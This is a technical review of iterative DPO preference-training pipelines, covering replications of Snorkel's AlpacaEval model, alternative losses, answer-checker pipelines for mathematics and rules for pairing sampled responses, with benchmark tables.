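In January 2024 Snorkel AI, which develops training data, put a model called Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO near the top of the AlpacaEval leaderboard. According to Snorkel AI's *How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we’re not there anymore)* (2024), the team chose DPO because the loss had exploded in its earlier reinforcement learning experiments and the model had sometimes become very repetitive. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, copied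 the setup for a comparison, and their description adds several details. The loop runs as follows:

1. Start from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open model that already follows instructions.
2. Take about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, without the answers that come with them. Split the prompts into three parts and use one part per round.
3. Let the current model write several answers to each prompt.
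4. Rank the answers with PairRM, a small reward model.
5. Pair the highest-ranked answer with the lowest-ranked one and discard the rest.
6. Train with DPO, then move on to the next part of the prompts with the new model.

Because of the split, the model never sees the same prompt in two rounds, which should reduce overfitting.

PairRM has only 0.4 billion parameters. It takes a prompt and two answers and returns a relative reward, whose sigmoid estimates the probability that the first answer is better. Its comparisons can form a cycle, with A rated above B, B above C and C above A. To rank the answers, Wu, Sun and colleagues scored each one by its average relative reward against all the sampled answers.

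Snorkel AI reports that its model ranked second for over a month, more than seven points ahead of the next-best competitor and behind only GPT-4, whose answers were the baseline for every model. By April 2024 the model had fallen to 12th place. Newer models account for part of the fall, but the company attributes most of it to answer length. Both PairRM and the leaderboard's evaluator favoured longer answers, so training pushed the model to write more. Snorkel AI asked the leaderboard's maintainers to correct for length, and the correction lowered the model's score from 34.9 to 30.0.

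Those two scores appear to depend on a second use of the judge, PairRM, after training. When Wu, Sun and colleagues graded the released model on single answers, it had a raw win rate of 30.22% and a length-controlled win rate of 26.39%. When the model wrote 16 answers to each test prompt and PairRM picked the best, the rates were 34.86% and 29.97%, which match Snorkel AI's figures after rounding. A group that repeated the training perfectly but graded single answers would therefore fall more than four points short of the leaderboard's raw win rate of 34.9%.

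The released model is still a clear improvement on the original Mistral model, whose raw and length-controlled win rates were 14.72% and 17.11%. About 60% of the raw gain remains after the adjustment for length. Its score rose from 12.6 to 20.7 on the harder prompts of Arena-Hard, but only from 7.51 to 7.58 on MT-Bench.

### Two attempts to rebuild it

Wu, Sun and colleagues used iterative DPO as a baseline for their new method, and He and colleagues did the same for theirs. Both groups used Snorkel's starting model, prompts, three-way split and judge, so their baselines are unusually close to replications. The two baselines are not independent of each other, because the papers share two authors.

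| Model | DPO rounds | Length-controlled win rate, % | Raw win rate, % | Mean answer length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 0 | 17.11 | 14.72 | 1,676 |
| Snorkel's released model | 3 | 26.39 | 30.22 | 2,736 |
| Wu, Sun and colleagues, DPO baseline | 1 | 23.81 | 20.44 | 1,723 |
| | 2 | 24.23 | 24.46 | 2,028 |
| | 3 | 22.30 | 23.39 | 2,189 |
| He and colleagues, DPO baseline | 1 | 25.35 | 30.71 | 2,369 |
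| | 2 | 26.92 | 32.54 | 2,529 |
| | 3 | 29.95 | 37.64 | 2,736 |

Neither baseline reproduces Snorkel's result. On the length-controlled measure, one scores about four points lower and the other about four points higher. He et al.'s final model has the same average answer length as Snorkel's, so longer answers cannot explain its higher score.

After one round, the two baselines agree fairly well, with length-controlled gains of 6.7 and 8.2 points. Their raw win rates differ by ten points because He and colleagues' model already wrote much longer answers. The baselines disagree more after that, with one losing 1.5 points between rounds 1 and 3 and the other gaining 4.6.

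The amount of training may partly explain the difference. Wu, Sun and colleagues carried the model from the first pass over each round's data into the next round, whereas the DPO models from He and colleagues come from passes 1, 3 and 4 of rounds 1, 2 and 3 respectively. But training cannot fully explain it, because the models' responses differed in length even after a single pass. The groups also selected settings differently. Wu, Sun and colleagues tuned their baseline to maximise its win rate according to PairRM on held-out prompts, which may not maximise the win rate according to GPT-4.

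He and colleagues' description could lead to errors in another attempt to repeat the work. It gives about 2,000 prompts per round in one place and about 20,000 in another, but only the larger number fits a three-way split of the dataset. It also describes the model as sampling "five pairs of responses" per prompt, which could mean five answers or ten.

The gains on AlpacaEval did not carry over to MT-Bench. The average score in He and colleagues' experiment was 7.64 before training, then 7.63, 7.52 and 7.43 after the first, second and third rounds. On the five categories closest to the training prompts, such as writing and roleplay, the final model scored 9.14, the same as the starting model. The decline therefore came from mathematics, coding and reasoning, where the average must have dropped from about 5.1 to 4.6.

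Wu, Sun and colleagues instead saw an immediate drop from 7.51 to 7.02, then a slight recovery to 7.09. Small changes on this benchmark mean little, since the two papers' scores for the same starting model differ by 0.13, more than either of the later drops in He and colleagues' run. But neither baseline ended above its starting point.

Losses in arithmetic are easier to see on GSM8K, a test with known answers. In Wu, Sun and colleagues' evaluation, accuracy fell from 41.93% to 36.77% for Snorkel's model and to 32.30% for their own third-round DPO model. As He and colleagues point out, UltraFeedback was not designed for mathematics or code, and the model never saw correct answers. Snorkel's average over six standard tests still rose slightly, from 65.74 to 66.31. Part of that rise came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. UltraFeedback draws partly on TruthfulQA's questions,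 so the gain there is weak evidence of a general improvement.

### How the baseline changes the verdict on a new method

The method that Wu, Sun and colleagues propose, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), keeps the same loop but replaces the DPO loss. Where DPO trains only the gap between two answers, SPPO gives each answer its own target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(h(y) - \eta\,[\hat{P}(y) - \tfrac{1}{2}]\big)^2\Big]$$

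Here $h(y)$ is the log-ratio from the DPO loss, $\hat{P}(y)$ is PairRM's average estimate of the probability that answer $y$ beats the model's own sampled answers, and $\eta$ is a constant that sets the scale. If an answer wins half its comparisons, the target is zero and its probability should stay the same. Answers that win more often than that should become more probable, and those that win less often should become less probable.

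Over three rounds, SPPO reached length-controlled win rates of 24.79, 26.89 and 28.53%. The final figure is 6.2 points higher than that of Wu, Sun and colleagues' own iterative DPO run, but only 2.1 points higher than that of Snorkel's model, which the group uses as the DPO result in its main comparison. It is 1.4 points lower than that of the DPO run that He and colleagues published later. The apparent advantage of SPPO's loss over DPO's therefore depends on which group's DPO run is used for comparison.

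Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), at Meta, have since compared the SPPO and DPO losses without iterating. They used both as baselines for their own method, POWER-DL, in *Sail into the Headwind*, which tested four setups with Llama-3-8B models. SPPO had the higher length-controlled win rate in two setups and DPO in the other two. SPPO led by 7.7 points in one setup and trailed by 6.5 in another. Neither loss was reliably better, and a comparison in a single setup could have favoured either.

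He and colleagues' method, Accelerated Preference Optimization, keeps the DPO loss and adds a step between rounds. If a round has changed the model's weights in some direction, the extra step moves them further the same way:

$$\theta_{\text{next}} = \theta_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}})$$

The old and new weights are those at the end of the previous and current rounds, and $\alpha$ was 0.3. The step needs no data or training. It comes from Nesterov's momentum, a standard way to speed up optimisation.

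For ordinary iterative DPO, He and colleagues proved that the distance from the best possible reward has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to the number of rounds, and momentum reduces it by a further factor of $1-\alpha$. The other comes from limited data and grows with more rounds and larger $\alpha$. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the language model can represent every update exactly. So theory gives some reason to expect later rounds to help, but only if each round has enough fresh pairs.

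In the experiment, the accelerated version scored 25.35, 29.56 and 31.73%, finishing 1.8 points above the group's own DPO baseline. That difference is small compared with the variation in a related test. When He and colleagues varied $\alpha$ after the first round, the win rate rose from 25.30% at 0.2 to 28.23% at 0.3, then fell to 24.40% at 0.4. There is no obvious reason for the true effect to rise and fall like this, so much of the variation is probably noise.

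### RLHF Workflow, a recipe written for others to repeat

Whereas Snorkel released a model, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, aimed to release everything, including their models, datasets, settings and step-by-step code guides. They did so because they found that most open-source projects still covered only one-off training. Another group could rerun this pipeline, but could only reimplement the one in Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding paper.

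To keep the whole process open, they began with the pretrained Llama-3-8B and did their own supervised fine-tuning on public instruction datasets. They then trained two candidate judges on a large mixture of public preference data:

- The Bradley–Terry reward model reads one answer and returns a score.
- The pairwise preference model reads two answers, labelled A and B, and predicts which letter comes next. Its estimate that the first answer is better is the probability of "A" divided by the combined probability of "A" and "B". Random ordering during training reduces the bias towards one position.

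On RewardBench, the reward model and the pairwise model judged chat about equally well, but the pairwise model was more accurate on reasoning (94.7% against 86.4%). The group still used the reward model in the training loop. It needs only one score per answer to rank many answers, while a pairwise model needs many more comparisons. It is also easier to subtract a length penalty from a score.

Each of the three rounds used 20,000 new prompts from a mixture of six public sources. The current model wrote half of its answers at a temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7, up to 2,048 tokens each, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a pair. The description is otherwise careful, but it gives the number of answers per prompt as 8 in one passage and 16 in another. The released code should settle such questions for a rerun, but anyone reimplementing the method from the text alone would have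 to guess.

The sampling rule is a practical substitute for the two-model method in the theory behind the pipeline. In that method, one model makes the best use of what it has learned so far, while a second explores answers whose quality the data leave uncertain, without moving too far from the first. Comparing their answers yields more information than comparing two similar ones. Nobody can calculate that uncertainty exactly for a large language model, so Dong and colleagues treated the best and worst of the sampled answers as the output of two different models, and varied the temperature for extra diversity.

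Training also differs from He and colleagues' version of the loop in two ways. The reference model is always the original fine-tuned model, so β, set to 0.1, limits how far the trained model moves from it over all rounds. Each round also trains on all pairs collected so far. It makes two passes over them, with batches of 128 and a peak learning rate of 5e-7. The group started each round from the previous round's model, because restarting from the original one, as Xiong and colleagues had done, took twice as long and brought no visible benefit.

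| Llama-3-8B model | Length-controlled win rate, % | Arena-Hard | GSM8K, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 10.2 | 5.6 | 74.2 |
| One-off DPO | 22.5 | 22.4 | 79.8 |
| Iterative DPO | 31.3 | 29.1 | 80.7 |
| Iterative DPO with a length penalty | 38.1 | 22.1 | 78.8 |
| Iterative DPO with another judge, UltraRM-13B | 20.7 | 24.3 | 78.9 |

One-off DPO gained 12.3 points over the fine-tuned model and iterative DPO gained 21.1, so the extra rounds and fresh answers account for at most 8.8 points. MT-Bench rose from 7.69 to 8.17 with one-off DPO and to 8.46 with iterative DPO. Unlike in the Mistral runs, arithmetic did not get worse, possibly because the prompts and the judge's training data included mathematics and code this time.

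The same loop with a different reward model did worse than one-off DPO on the length-controlled measure. The length penalty improved results on that measure but hurt them on Arena-Hard, which does not correct for length. A rerun that changed the reward model or the length penalty could therefore appear to succeed or fail depending on the benchmark.

Dong and colleagues' published model scored 31.3% on AlpacaEval. They mention reaching 44.84%, but with a significant drop on academic tests, and say that they chose which model to present by having people read answers to randomly chosen prompts. They also found that the published model scored 37.2% under a different evaluator configuration. The 31.3% score is a reasonable target for a rerun only with the same evaluator configuration and the same choice of model.

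### Whether the judge or the fresh answers produce the gain

Zhang and colleagues took their reward-model design partly from RLHF Workflow and asked why iterative DPO beats one-off DPO. If both start from the same preference pairs, a reward model trained on those pairs adds no new information about what people prefer. The usual explanation is that the language model benefits from training on its own recent answers. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the reward model also helps because it learns more from the same pairs.

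They tested this with Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on single-turn conversations from a public Anthropic dataset. A larger reward model, built from Mistral-7B-Instruct, stood in for true human preferences, labelling the training pairs and grading the finished models. This setup is artificial, but the right answer is known and GPT-4's bias towards longer answers does not affect the results.

Iterative DPO ran for three rounds, each with a third of the prompts and eight answers per prompt. Its final average win rate was 72.69% when a separate reward model judged the answers and 66.76% when DPO's implicit reward was used instead. One-off DPO reached 63.26%, so fresh answers helped even with the implicit reward, and using the separate reward model added almost six points more.

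One reason may be that the implicit reward memorises its training data too easily. When Zhang and colleagues assigned the preferred answer in each pair at random, DPO learned the labels almost perfectly, while a separate reward model built from the same language model did not. This fits the sharp decline of the CREAM paper's self-rewarding baselines, which also relied on the implicit reward, although those experiments differed in many other ways.

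Their own method, DP3O, is meant to get the benefit of the reward model without any new answers. It trains the reward model on the existing pairs and then uses that model's confidence to soften each label. Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer a 70% chance of being better. If the method gives equal weight to that estimate and the original label, DPO trains towards a preference of 85% instead of 100%. CREAM's loss has the same form, but uses a single confidence level for the whole round.

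The table shows average win rates against the starting model and the dataset's chosen answers. In the noisy versions, the group swapped some of the preference labels.

| Method | No added noise, % | 30% of labels swapped, % | 45% of labels swapped, % | Training time, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off DPO | 63.26 | 49.13 | 37.62 | 0.92 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.24 | 40.85 | 19.34 | – |
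| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.84 | 44.15 | 12.80 | – |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.69 | 54.40 | 11.33 | 2.67 |
| DP3O | 67.95 | 59.60 | 39.89 | 1.55 |

Iterative DPO took 2.9 times as long as one-off DPO because it had to generate and judge new answers. DP3O took 42% less time than iterative DPO, and about half the time in a larger test with Mistral-7B. Without added noise, DP3O scored nearly five points lower than iterative DPO, though Zhang and colleagues call the two methods comparable. Because the gap favours iterative DPO over their own method, it is fairly good evidence that they tested iterative DPO properly.

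In this experiment the first round was the weakest, and iterative DPO overtook one-off DPO only in the third. Each round had a third of the prompts, while one-off DPO had all of them from the start, so the first rounds were at a disadvantage. When 45% of the labels were swapped, the fixed reward model learned very little, and each further round that relied on it made the language model worse.

### How much of the gain recurs

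The table shows gains in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in percentage points above each run's starting model. Rashidinejad and Tian's figures come from the two setups in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote fresh answers and a reward model called Armo ranked them. Each setup is equivalent to one round of the loop.

| DPO run | Starting model | Judge | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
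| Snorkel | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | PairRM | – | +9.3 |
| Wu, Sun and colleagues, baseline | Same | PairRM | +6.7 | +5.2 |
| He and colleagues, baseline | Same | PairRM | +8.2 | +12.8 |
| Rashidinejad and Tian, baseline, HelpSteer2 prompts | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Armo | +7.5 | – |
| Rashidinejad and Tian, baseline, UltraFeedback prompts | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Armo | +10.8 | – |
| Dong and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, own fine-tuning | Own reward model | – | +21.1 |

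The first-round gain recurs in all four runs for which it was reported with models that already followed instructions. It ranges from 6.7 to 10.8 points across two model families, two judges and two sets of prompts. All four runs are baselines in papers that favour another method, so careless tuning would tend to make these gains too small. The gains are also much larger than those self-judging usually produced. After two rounds, the PairRM baselines had gained 7.1 and 9.8 points, while the largest length-controlled gain from two rounds of prompted self-judging was 4.9 points and most were below 2.

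The contribution of later rounds is far less certain. Only two runs on this benchmark allow it to be measured separately, and although they used the same model, prompts and judge, their results differ even on whether later rounds helped or hurt. Snorkel's total gain of 9.3 points falls between the totals of those two runs and is consistent with either a modest gain from later rounds or none. Dong and colleagues' much larger total is weak evidence about later rounds, because their starting model had received no preference training and had far more room to improve.

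Only the gains are comparable across these papers. Rashidinejad and Tian report a length-controlled win rate of 33.41% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct before any further training, while Wu, Sun and colleagues report 22.92%. This 10.5-point difference is almost as large as the biggest first-round gain in the table.

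## Pipelines that check answers against a known solution

A judge trained on preferences brings its own biases into training, including a bias towards long answers. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, a short program can replace the judge by extracting the final answer from each response and comparing it with the answer key. The label then no longer depends on style or length. But the program doesn't check the reasoning, so a wrong argument that reaches the right answer counts as correct. It also can't produce a preference pair when the model's responses to a prompt are all correct or all incorrect.

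### One problem, eight solutions

Suppose the prompt says that a jug holds 2 litres of water, Mia pours out three glasses of ¼ litre each, and the model must work out how much is left. The answer is 5/4 litres. The model writes eight solutions:

| Solution | Working | Final answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 − 3 × ¼ | 5/4 | Correct |
| 4 | (2 + 3) × ¼ | 5/4 | Correct, by luck |
| 5 | 2 − 0.75 | 1.25 | Correct, if the checker recognises equal values |
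| 6 | 2 − ¼ | 7/4 | Wrong |
| 7 | 3 × ¼ | 3/4 | Wrong |
| 8 | 2 + 3 × ¼ | 11/4 | Wrong |

Lanchantin and colleagues picked one correct and one wrong solution at random. Here that would give the nonsensical solution 4 a one in five chance of being the chosen answer. A checker that required an exact text match would also mark solution 5 wrong, and training could then discourage sound reasoning. To avoid this, they used a tool that recognises different ways of writing the same number.

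If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent samples include both a right and a wrong answer is $1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$. For eight samples, this chance is 99% when $p$ is 0.5 but only 34% when $p$ is 0.05 or 0.95. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, about half of the mathematics prompts in each batch yielded no preference pair.

Removing prompts on which every sampled answer is wrong may help. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* that a basic reinforcement learning method worked significantly better without them.

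### Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization

The best-known pipeline of this kind comes from Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They started from Llama-2-70B-Chat and used the roughly 7,500 training problems of GSM8K, the arithmetic benchmark. Each round went as follows:

1. The current model wrote 30 solutions to each problem. The temperature was 0.8 in rounds 1 and 2, and 1.3 in rounds 3 and 4, in the hope of still getting enough wrong solutions.
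2. The checker sorted the solutions into a correct and a wrong group. The human-written solution from the dataset joined the correct group, so that group was never empty.
3. The group stepped through both lists together, restarting a list when it ran out, until they had 10 pairs. In the example above, the first four pairs would be 1 and 6, 2 and 7, 3 and 8, and 4 and 6. They dropped problems with no wrong solutions.
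4. Training on the resulting 55,000 to 60,000 pairs started from the current model, which also served as the reference.

They added a term to the DPO loss that directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_c, y_r) - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{|y_c|}$$

Here $|y_c|$ is the length of the chosen answer, including its reasoning, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the new term, set to 1, which was chosen from four values tried. Plain DPO can make both answers less probable, and the new term counters that risk.

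Pang and colleagues ran the same recipe on MATH (competition problems) and ARC (science questions). The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

| Training of Llama-2-70B-Chat | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions only | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| Plain DPO, one round | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| DPO with likelihood term, round 1 | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |
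| Round 2 | 78.0 | 19.9 | 86.2 |
| Round 3 | 81.1 | 20.8 | 86.7 |
| Round 4 | 81.6 | – | – |

Accuracy on GSM8K reached 78.0% after a second round, but only 74.8% when the number of pairs in round 1 was doubled instead, so extra data doesn't fully explain the second round's benefit. Part of the overall gain is probably from more consistent answers. The untrained model already reached 70.7% when scored on the most common of 32 sampled answers, so it could often produce the right answer but didn't do so reliably.

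ARC is a harder test of the checker because a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Accuracy still rose in every round, but wrong answers quickly became scarce, and the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then 5,000.

No other group appears to have repeated the GSM8K experiment on Llama-2-70B-Chat, in which accuracy rose from 55.6% to 81.6%. The paper has no link to code.

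The closest work to a reimplementation is *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), which also samples 30 solutions per problem and checks the final answer, but lets the model run Python code while solving the problem. It filters out one kind of lucky answer, in which the code returns an error but the model still gives the right answer, presumably from memory. Over three rounds, its version of DPO raised the GSM8K accuracy of Gemma-1.1-it-7B, a small open model from Google, from 77.5% to 81.5%, 82.5% and then 83.9%.

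Its plain iterative DPO baseline improved all four starting models, by 1.1 to 4.2 points on GSM8K and 2.1 to 2.8 on MATH. These gains are much smaller than Pang and colleagues', but the starting models had already trained on up to 510,000 solutions to problems from the same two datasets.

### Is the likelihood term necessary?

Pang and colleagues added a negative log-likelihood term to the DPO loss and called it crucial. After one round of training on the same preference pairs, accuracy was higher with the term than without it by 11.3 points on GSM8K, 5.3 on MATH and 2.0 on ARC. On GSM8K, the probability of the chosen answers fell during training with plain DPO and rose when the term was included. They did not report results for several rounds of training without the term.

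Later results are mixed. Lanchantin and colleagues, who include three of the original authors, saw no benefit from the term on mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but noted that their chosen answers had not lost much probability in the first place. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, the term made results worse unless the starting model had received too little fine-tuning. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO with the term beat plain DPO on a task with no answer checker.

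The simplest explanation is that the term fixes a problem that only some setups have. That doesn't fully account for the GSM8K result, where plain DPO reached only 60.3% even after Pang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on the correct solutions. Anyone building such a pipeline should probably test it with and without the term.

### Six rounds on a small budget

Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, studied the method independently and used the plain DPO loss. Their main run started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba specialised in mathematics, and used 8,000 of the harder MATH training problems. They chose the pairs using only the checker's labels. Progress had nearly stopped after three rounds at a temperature of 0.7, so they raised the temperature to 1.0 for rounds 4 and 5 and to 1.2 for round 6, which brought further gains.

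The DPO run raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 32.0% to 48.2%. Two models trained by reinforcement learning from the same base model on the same number of problems, SimpleRL-Zero and PURE-VR, scored 48.8% and 47.7%. The DPO run took about a day on four A800 GPUs, while SimpleRL-Zero took a day and a half on 32 H100s and PURE-VR took a day on eight A100s. Accuracy also rose outside these benchmarks, from 64.0% to 68.5% on Chinese mathematics problems and from 58.3% to 59.3% on science questions.

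### Do the scores hold up?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, re-evaluated several of these models, or retrained them with the official code, to compare them with their own method. Their average for Tu and colleagues' model was 46.9%, only 1.3 points below the original figure. They had no reason to inflate the score of a competing model.

The three groups' results have three benchmarks in common. DPO-R1-Zero, another iterative DPO model, was trained on a much larger set of problems. Xiong and colleagues used its code for their own DPO run.

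| Model | Scores from | Math500, % | Minerva Math, % | OlympiadBench, % | Average, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, untrained | Tu and colleagues | 64.8 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 35.3 |
| | Liu and colleagues | 66.2 | 10.7 | 24.1 | 33.7 |
| | Xiong and colleagues | 41.3 | 11.0 | 18.6 | 23.6 |
| Tu and colleagues' DPO model | Tu and colleagues | 74.8 | 35.3 | 36.9 | 49.0 |
| | Liu and colleagues | 76.0 | 30.9 | 38.2 | 48.4 |
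| DPO-R1-Zero | Tu and colleagues | 76.8 | 30.9 | 37.9 | 48.5 |
| | Liu and colleagues | 75.4 | 27.6 | 38.8 | 47.3 |
| Xiong and colleagues' DPO run | Xiong and colleagues | 76.0 | 31.2 | 39.3 | 48.8 |

The trained models' averages all fall between 47.3% and 49.0%. They agree much more closely than the PairRM rebuilds, where two runs with the same model, prompts and judge ended more than seven points apart. But the untrained model's average varies by almost 12 points. An untrained model is probably more sensitive to prompt wording and sampling temperature, and part of what it learns in training may be how to present its answers properly. Only the final scores are therefore comparable across papers here, whereas only the gains were comparable on the chat benchmarks.

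The claim that iterative DPO matches reinforcement learning is less well supported. In Liu and colleagues' evaluation, PURE-VR scored 37.6% instead of 47.7%, and SimpleRL-Zero scored 45.7% instead of 48.8%. Most of the difference for SimpleRL-Zero comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. Four fewer correct answers there lower the five-benchmark average by 2.7 points. Xiong and colleagues left AIME out because its results were so noisy.

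Iterative DPO averaged 48.8% on their three benchmarks, compared with 56.3% for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek R1. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and rewards each one according to how far it exceeds the group's average. Fine-tuning on correct answers alone also beat iterative DPO, at 52.3%. This contradicts both Pang and colleagues and *Building Math Agents*, where DPO, which also trains on wrong answers, did better than fine-tuning on correct ones.

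Careless tuning is less likely than usual to explain the result, because Xiong and Yao had helped write the DPO code. But the other methods sampled new answers after every 1,024 prompts. If the DPO run did so less often, as is usual, the comparison mixes the effects of the loss and of fresher data.

### Offline, semi-online and online training

Lanchantin and colleagues separated those two effects by including fully online GRPO in their comparison of offline and fresher DPO. With equally fresh answers, DPO did about as well as GRPO. GRPO reached 58.1% on Math500, within the range of the semi-online and online DPO runs and more than four points above offline DPO. The standard errors were between 1.1 and 1.6 points, so the advantage of fresh answers is fairly clear, but the differences among the versions that used them could be chance. The pattern was the same on a larger test of 1,980 problems,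 where offline DPO scored 36.4%, the fresher DPO versions scored 39.3% to 39.6%, and GRPO scored 38.8%.

Refreshing the sampling weights every 100 updates was enough on mathematics. With batches of 64, that is about 6,400 pairs between refreshes, close to the size of one of Tu and colleagues' rounds. The mathematics result is therefore better evidence for ordinary iterative DPO than the chat result, where training with the same interval was too unstable to use.

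A correctness check didn't entirely remove the effects of length. Early in training, the model's shorter answers were more likely to be right. When Lanchantin and colleagues left the reference model fixed, the answers in some runs shrank until accuracy fell.

Offline training can rival online training. *Aletheia* (2026), which trains models to judge computer code, built its offline pairs from 100 outputs per prompt, and its larger DPO models performed comparably to fully online GRPO. These outputs came from models similar to those being trained, which may have made fresh sampling less important.

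### Separating the checker from the base model

The checker's contribution is easy to overestimate when a pipeline starts from a newer model. Qwen2.5-7B scored 86.4% on GSM8K before Tu and colleagues trained it, which is higher than the 81.6% Pang and colleagues reached with a model ten times as large.

Tu and colleagues also ran a more useful comparison, in which they trained three base models with one round of DPO using different judges. One reward model scored whole solutions, and another scored each step and took the lowest as the solution's score. The last column adds rejected answers that the step-scoring model rated highly but the checker marked wrong. The figures are average percentage accuracy on four mathematics tests.

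| Base model | Before DPO | Checker | Whole-solution reward model | Step reward model | Step reward model and checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 63.0 | 62.2 | 62.8 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.0 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 25.4 | 25.7 | 25.4 | 26.4 | 26.5 |

Changing the judge moved the result by less than two points on any model, but whether there was any real gain depended on the base model. The judges were not fully independent, because the group had used known answers to filter the reward models' training data. But Liu and colleagues reached 47.8% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Armo, a general-purpose reward model, and no checker. Their method also reset part of the model's weights during training, so the result is only suggestive.

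Tu and colleagues think Llama failed because, unlike Qwen, it does not check its own work or backtrack. A shortage of correct answers may also have contributed. Llama3.1-8B solved only 48.2% of the Math500 problems at least once in eight attempts, against 87.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Many of Llama's prompts therefore had no correct answer to pair with a wrong one.

The failure does not extend to Llama models in general, since Llama-2-70B-Chat and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both improved with a checker. Online DPO on mathematics with a checker raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 58.7%, whereas online DPO on chat prompts with a reward model lowered it to 35.0%. The two runs used different prompts as well as different judges, so the gap cannot be attributed to the checker alone.

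## How responses are sampled and pairs are chosen

Two pipelines with the same starting model and judge can train on quite different data, because each team decides which prompts to use, how many answers to sample, how random the sampling should be, and which scored answers to pair. Papers often cover all of this in two or three sentences, although some of these decisions can change the result by ten points or more.

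### Where the prompts come from

Some of the pipelines described so far used new prompts in every round, and others reused the same ones. Reuse doesn't necessarily stop progress, since accuracy in Pang and colleagues' run rose for four rounds, but the DICE paper gives it as a suspected partial cause of that pipeline's third-round decline. Neither study compared the same pipeline with and without new prompts, so the effect of reuse is still unknown.

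The choice of prompt set seems to matter moderately. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) trained two 8B Llama models, each on its own answers to prompts from either UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2, another public preference dataset. The length-controlled win rate with UltraFeedback was 2.2 points higher than with HelpSteer2 for one model and 0.1 points lower for the other. Rashidinejad and Tian's DPO baselines differed by 3.3 points between the same two sets.

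### Five answers and three pairing rules

Suppose a reward model scores five answers to one prompt at A = 4.0, B = 3.5, C = 2.0, D = 2.0 and E = 0.5. The table lists the pairs each rule produces, with the chosen answer first.

| Rule | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Best against worst | A–E |
| Best against random | A–B, A–C, A–D or A–E, each with probability ¼ |
| Minimum gap, threshold 0.90 | A–E, B–E |
| Minimum gap, threshold 0.85 | A–E, B–E, A–C, A–D |
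| Minimum gap, threshold 0.80 | A–E, B–E, A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D, C–E, D–E |

The minimum-gap rule comes from Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*. It keeps every pair for which

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_c - r_r}{\tau}\right) > \eta$$

where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers and $\eta$ is the threshold. With $\tau = 1$, the three thresholds in the table correspond to score gaps of about 2.2, 1.7 and 1.4. The paper calls $\tau$ a temperature, but it only rescales the gaps. The sampling temperature was a separate setting, and anyone reimplementing the method could easily confuse the two.

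The tie between C and D does little harm here because it only removes the pair C–D. A tie at the top causes more trouble. If B also scored 4.0, best-against-worst selection would need a rule for choosing between A and B, and best-against-random selection would pair the two a quarter of the time, teaching the model an arbitrary preference. If all five scores were equal, code that takes the first maximum and the first minimum would select the same answer twice. Such a pair has no gradient but still inflates the reported number of pairs. Exact ties are rare with a reward model that returns decimals and common with a judge that gives whole marks out of 5.

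An answer checker gives only two scores, so nearly every response ties with another and the pairing rule has to specify which ones to use. *Q-Reflector* (2026), which trains a model to assess actions in a graphical interface from before-and-after images, gives an unusually complete rule. The model generates five responses per input at temperature 0.8. The pipeline discards truncated, badly formatted and duplicate responses, keeps at most the first two wrong ones, and pairs each with a correct one. The 880 inputs yielded 559 pairs, so at least 321 inputs yielded none.

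Khaki and colleagues compared the pairing rules on Llama-2-7B, with 16 answers per prompt. The win rates below are from the original AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. They are based on 300 questions and have standard errors of 2.3 to 2.8 points.

| Rule, on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts | Pairs | MT-Bench | Win rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 5.12 | 60.2 |
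| Best against random | 10,300 | 5.07 | 70.0 |
| Best against worst | 10,300 | 5.34 | 72.5 |
| Minimum gap, 0.90 | 12,795 | 5.44 | 73.8 |
| Minimum gap, 0.85 | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.2 |
| Minimum gap, 0.80 | 63,938 | 5.36 | 79.7 |

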